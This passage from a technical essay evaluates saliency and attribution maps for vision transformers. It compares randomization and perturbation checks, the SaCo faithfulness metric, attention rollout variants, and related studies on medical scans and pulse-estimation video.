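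If a method returns exactly the same map for "dog" and "cat", the map can't show why the model chose one over the other, however well it does on other tests. The exception is a two-class model, where an unsigned map of how much each patch matters should be the same for both classes. A class-invariant map could still describe how information reaches the [CLS] token, because that question doesn't involve a class.

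Most failures are less clear than these because the map changes only partly. Yona and Greenfeld showed that the choice of task can keep maps similar, and trained lower layers can do the same. Some image structure survives even in methods that pass. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that randomizing the network turns a SmoothGrad map into a noisy edge detector, not pure noise. A moderate similarity score is therefore a reason to investigate the method further, but not enough to reject it.

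Adversarial attacks, like weight replacement, can reveal a damaging invariance. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes an experiment in which Nie and colleagues used such attacks to make convolutional networks choose the wrong class. The Guided Backprop maps did not change. The networks' internal activations must have changed to produce a different prediction, so the maps could not have been tracking what determined the prediction.

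### Faithfulness scores can also mislead

Perturbation tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they record how the model's output changes when parts of the image are masked. But their rankings of methods can contradict those from the randomization check. Binder and colleagues note that both tests create unrealistic conditions. Randomization produces a model that nobody would use, and masking produces images unlike the model's training data.

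A useless map can do well on some perturbation scores. Average Drop measures how much confidence the model loses when it is given only what the map highlights, and Average Increase measures how often its confidence rises. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) introduced a deliberately useless map called Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel a score of 1 except the one in the top-left corner. Applying it leaves the image almost intact, so Fake-CAM gets nearly ideal results on both scores. It would fail the class and randomization checks, because it is the same for every class and every model, so these checks are still worth running alongside perturbation tests.

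Better-designed tests still give conflicting results. The XAI survey reports that insertion, deletion, ROAR and ROAD produce different rankings. ROAR retrains the model after removing the top-scoring pixels, while ROAD fills in the removed pixels so that they blend into the image.

### Removing one group of pixels at a time

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the problem to cumulative removal. Suppose a map ranks an elephant first and the sky last. A standard deletion test removes the sky only after removing the elephant and everything else, so it can't show how much the sky mattered by itself.

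They illustrate this with a photograph of a linnet, a small finch. They removed its pixels in three separate runs, ordered by Chefer and colleagues' earlier method, by last-layer attention and by random scores. In all three runs, the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it stayed that low. A measure that averages the drop over the whole removal gives all three maps high scores, including the random one.

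Wu and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale when they tested ten attribution methods on ImageNet and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-Base. On four common perturbation measures, random scores looked comparable to established methods and sometimes beat partial LRP or Chefer and colleagues' earlier method. Integrated Gradients came first on the three measures that remove the highest-scoring parts of the image first, and last on the one that removes the lowest-scoring parts first.

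The random control may have had an advantage. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel its own random score, so removing the "top" pixels damages every patch in the image. With most attribution maps, the top pixels form connected regions, so removing them leaves other patches untouched.

Their alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size.
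2. Add up the scores in each group.
3. Replace one group with the image's mean value, leaving the others intact, and record how far the predicted class's probability falls. Repeat for every group.
4. For each pair of groups, take the difference between their total scores. Give it a plus sign if the group with the higher score caused at least as large a fall, and a minus sign otherwise.
5. Add up the signed differences and divide by the sum of their sizes.

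The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.20, 0.02 and 0.05. Only the last two groups are in the wrong order, so

SaCo = (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.6.

Random scores should order each pair correctly half the time, so their expected SaCo is zero. In the experiments, their SaCo was close to zero on all three datasets.

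### How rollout scores

The table gives Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results, averaged over the three models. ATTCAT is another method that combines attention with class gradients.

| Map | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer and colleagues' earlier method | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
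| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Rollout does better than random scores, but its score is far below 1. With ten groups, combining attention across layers raises the score from 0.18 to 0.25. Adding gradients to last-layer attention raises it to 0.38, and doing both raises it to 0.46. Gradients raise the score by 106% for a single layer and 86% for all layers, while combining layers raises it by 34% without gradients and 20% with them.

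A map that changes with the target class does not necessarily score well. Partial LRP hardly changes with the target class, but it beats both rollout and the class-specific Grad-CAM at every group size.

The number of groups also affects the ranking. Rollout is slightly ahead of ATTCAT with five groups, but ATTCAT scores almost twice as high with twenty. Wu and colleagues recommend balancing detail against the amount of computation and offer no single correct number.

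SaCo's correlations with the four older measures were 0.18 to 0.22, while those measures had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SaCo captures something the others miss. That seems right, but a low correlation can't show whether what SaCo captures is faithfulness.

SaCo also depends on the contrast of the map. If we square the three scores in the example, their order stays the same but SaCo rises from 0.6 to 0.77, because the difference that counted against the map has shrunk. Wu and colleagues want the size of the differences to matter, since they treat a large gap in scores as a prediction of a large gap in effects. If a method is meant only to rank, the higher SaCo would not show that its map is more faithful.

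A class-blind map can also get a perfect SaCo. In the earlier dog-and-cat example, removing the dog patch lowers the probability of "dog", and removing the cat patch raises it. The attention map ranks the dog patch first, so it gets a SaCo of 1 for "dog", even though the map for "cat" would be identical.

### A control that improved the score

In the thesis *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) used SaCo to test a modified gradient-weighted rollout. The modification adds a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each patch's token as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each patch, Šula multiplies each feature's strength by its gradient for the target class and sums the products. The sum determines how much to raise or lower the attention to that patch.

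As a control, Šula shuffled the connections between the features and their gradients, so each feature kept its strength but was paired with the wrong gradient.

| Images | Gradient-weighted rollout | With features | With shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Endoscopy | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| ImageNet | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |

The real features improved SaCo on all three datasets and beat the shuffled features each time. But on endoscopy, the shuffled version also beat the original method, with about 40% of the real features' improvement. Its results on two other faithfulness measures barely changed or got slightly worse. Šula suggests that the sparse features reduce noise even when their meaning is lost. Alternatively, the adjustment may have changed the map's contrast in a way that raises the SaCo score. Either way, a gain in SaCo doesn't prove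 that a method works for the reason its designer intended.

The table also shows why SaCo scores from different studies are hard to compare. Gradient-weighted rollout scored 0.46 on ImageNet in Wu and colleagues' study and 0.25 in Šula's. Šula's study used a different model with larger patches, and it grouped whole patches instead of pixels.

### What a gradient adds on breast scans

Gradients may have helped in Wu and colleagues' study by adding information about the target class or by reducing the weight of unimportant attention. Their results don't separate the two effects, but Poolpol and colleagues' study of breast MRI scans comes closer.

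The study used 1,022 scans, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". Its model processes a scan slice by slice with a pretrained vision transformer, then combines the slices. It classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. The table shows how the deletion area (lower is better) depends on what replaces the removed patches. "Darkest value" means the lowest intensity in the scan itself, while the black and white fills lie outside the normal range. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

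| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Removed from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, even the best maps barely beat random order, probably because the fill disrupts the model so much that it hardly matters which patches are replaced first. The top two methods also swap ranks depending on the fill, although the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

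Poolpol and colleagues then made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging the maps for the three classes. They also used the absolute value of each gradient, so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another. These scores use removal from attention.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |
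| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, averaged | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Averaging over the classes removed almost all of gradient-weighted rollout's advantage over plain rollout on deletion and left it worse than plain rollout on insertion. This suggests that much of the benefit of gradients comes from class-specific information. But the averaged version also drops the signs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of class, and some other gradient methods lost little or nothing from averaging. The model also misclassified 43% of the scans. Still, plain rollout clearly beat random removal on deletion, so a class-agnostic map can contain useful information about a prediction.

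### Training the map to fit the object

If good localization meant good faithfulness, improving one should improve the other by a similar amount. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, provide a way to check. They train image classifiers with an extra penalty that pushes the model's map towards a human-made object mask:

penalty = average score outside the mask − average score inside it.

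The paper's "attention" map is a Grad-CAM map and doesn't use attention weights. Six models were trained on three datasets (breast ultrasounds, pets and flowers) and compared with the same models trained without the penalty.

The overlap between map and mask more than doubled in all 18 combinations. For a vision transformer on pet photographs, it rose from 7.9% to 79.9%. The perturbation results improved much less. Averaged over all the combinations, the deletion area fell by 13.6% and the insertion area rose by 6.4%. (The paper's headline gain of more than 35% comes from a comparison with models trained to follow rougher regions, which another model had produced.)

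These percentages measure different things, so we can't simply divide one by the other, but a map that overlaps the object ten times as well is not ten times as faithful. The training also changes the classifier, which may learn to rely more on the object, to shape its Grad-CAM map without changing the evidence it uses, or both. The improvement in the perturbation scores suggests that more than the map changed, but after this training a high overlap mostly confirms that the penalty worked.

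Chen and Nordling found a similar gap without training a model to produce better maps. They tested four methods on RhythmFormer, a transformer that estimates pulse from video. Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from input to output. Beyond Intuition combines rollout with value vectors and gradients. Chen and Nordling measured how much of each map fell on skin, and they adapted SaCo to the model's output, which is a pulse waveform instead of a class.

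| Map | Share on skin | SaCo |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Rollout | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Attention flow | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Beyond Intuition | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Attention flow puts much less of its map on skin than rollout does, yet their SaCo scores are almost the same. Rollout scores 0.85 here, far above its 0.25 on ImageNet. The score may be higher partly because the model has no classes to confuse, but the study also used eight groups and a much coarser grid, which could have affected it. In one clip, a person rubbed an eye for 6 of the 160 frames. Replacing those frames changed Beyond Intuition's SaCo score from −0.53 to 0.76, so a small change to the input can greatly change the score for a single example.

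Kibria and Lafond score faithfulness and localization separately because, they argue, no single metric fully captures the quality of an explanation. The CAMAL and RhythmFormer results support that choice.

### What each claim needs

The table lists claims that someone might make from a map for a photograph labelled "dog". Passing the checks makes a claim reasonable but doesn't prove it. Perturbation tests for claims about what the model used should include a random control and more than one way of removing patches.

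| Claim | Checks it needs | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| "The map outlines the dog." | Localization against an exact mask | Low overlap with the mask |
| "The map depends on what the model learned." | Randomization of all the weights that affect the map | No change in the map |
| "The [CLS] token gets most of its information from the dog." | Randomization, and a test of how far the final [CLS] vector moves without each region | The vector moves more without the background |
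| "The model used the dog to answer 'dog'." | Randomization, and perturbation tests on the "dog" score | Removing the dog has no more effect than removing random patches |
| "The dog is why it answered 'dog' and not 'wolf'." | The same tests on both scores, and a class check | The same map for both classes |
| "The grass counted against 'dog'." | A map with negative scores, and a test without the grass | The "dog" score falls without the grass |
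| "The model ignored the background." | Removal of the background alone, in several ways | The "dog" score changes consistently |
| "This method is more faithful than that one." | Several faithfulness measures on several models | The ranking reverses |
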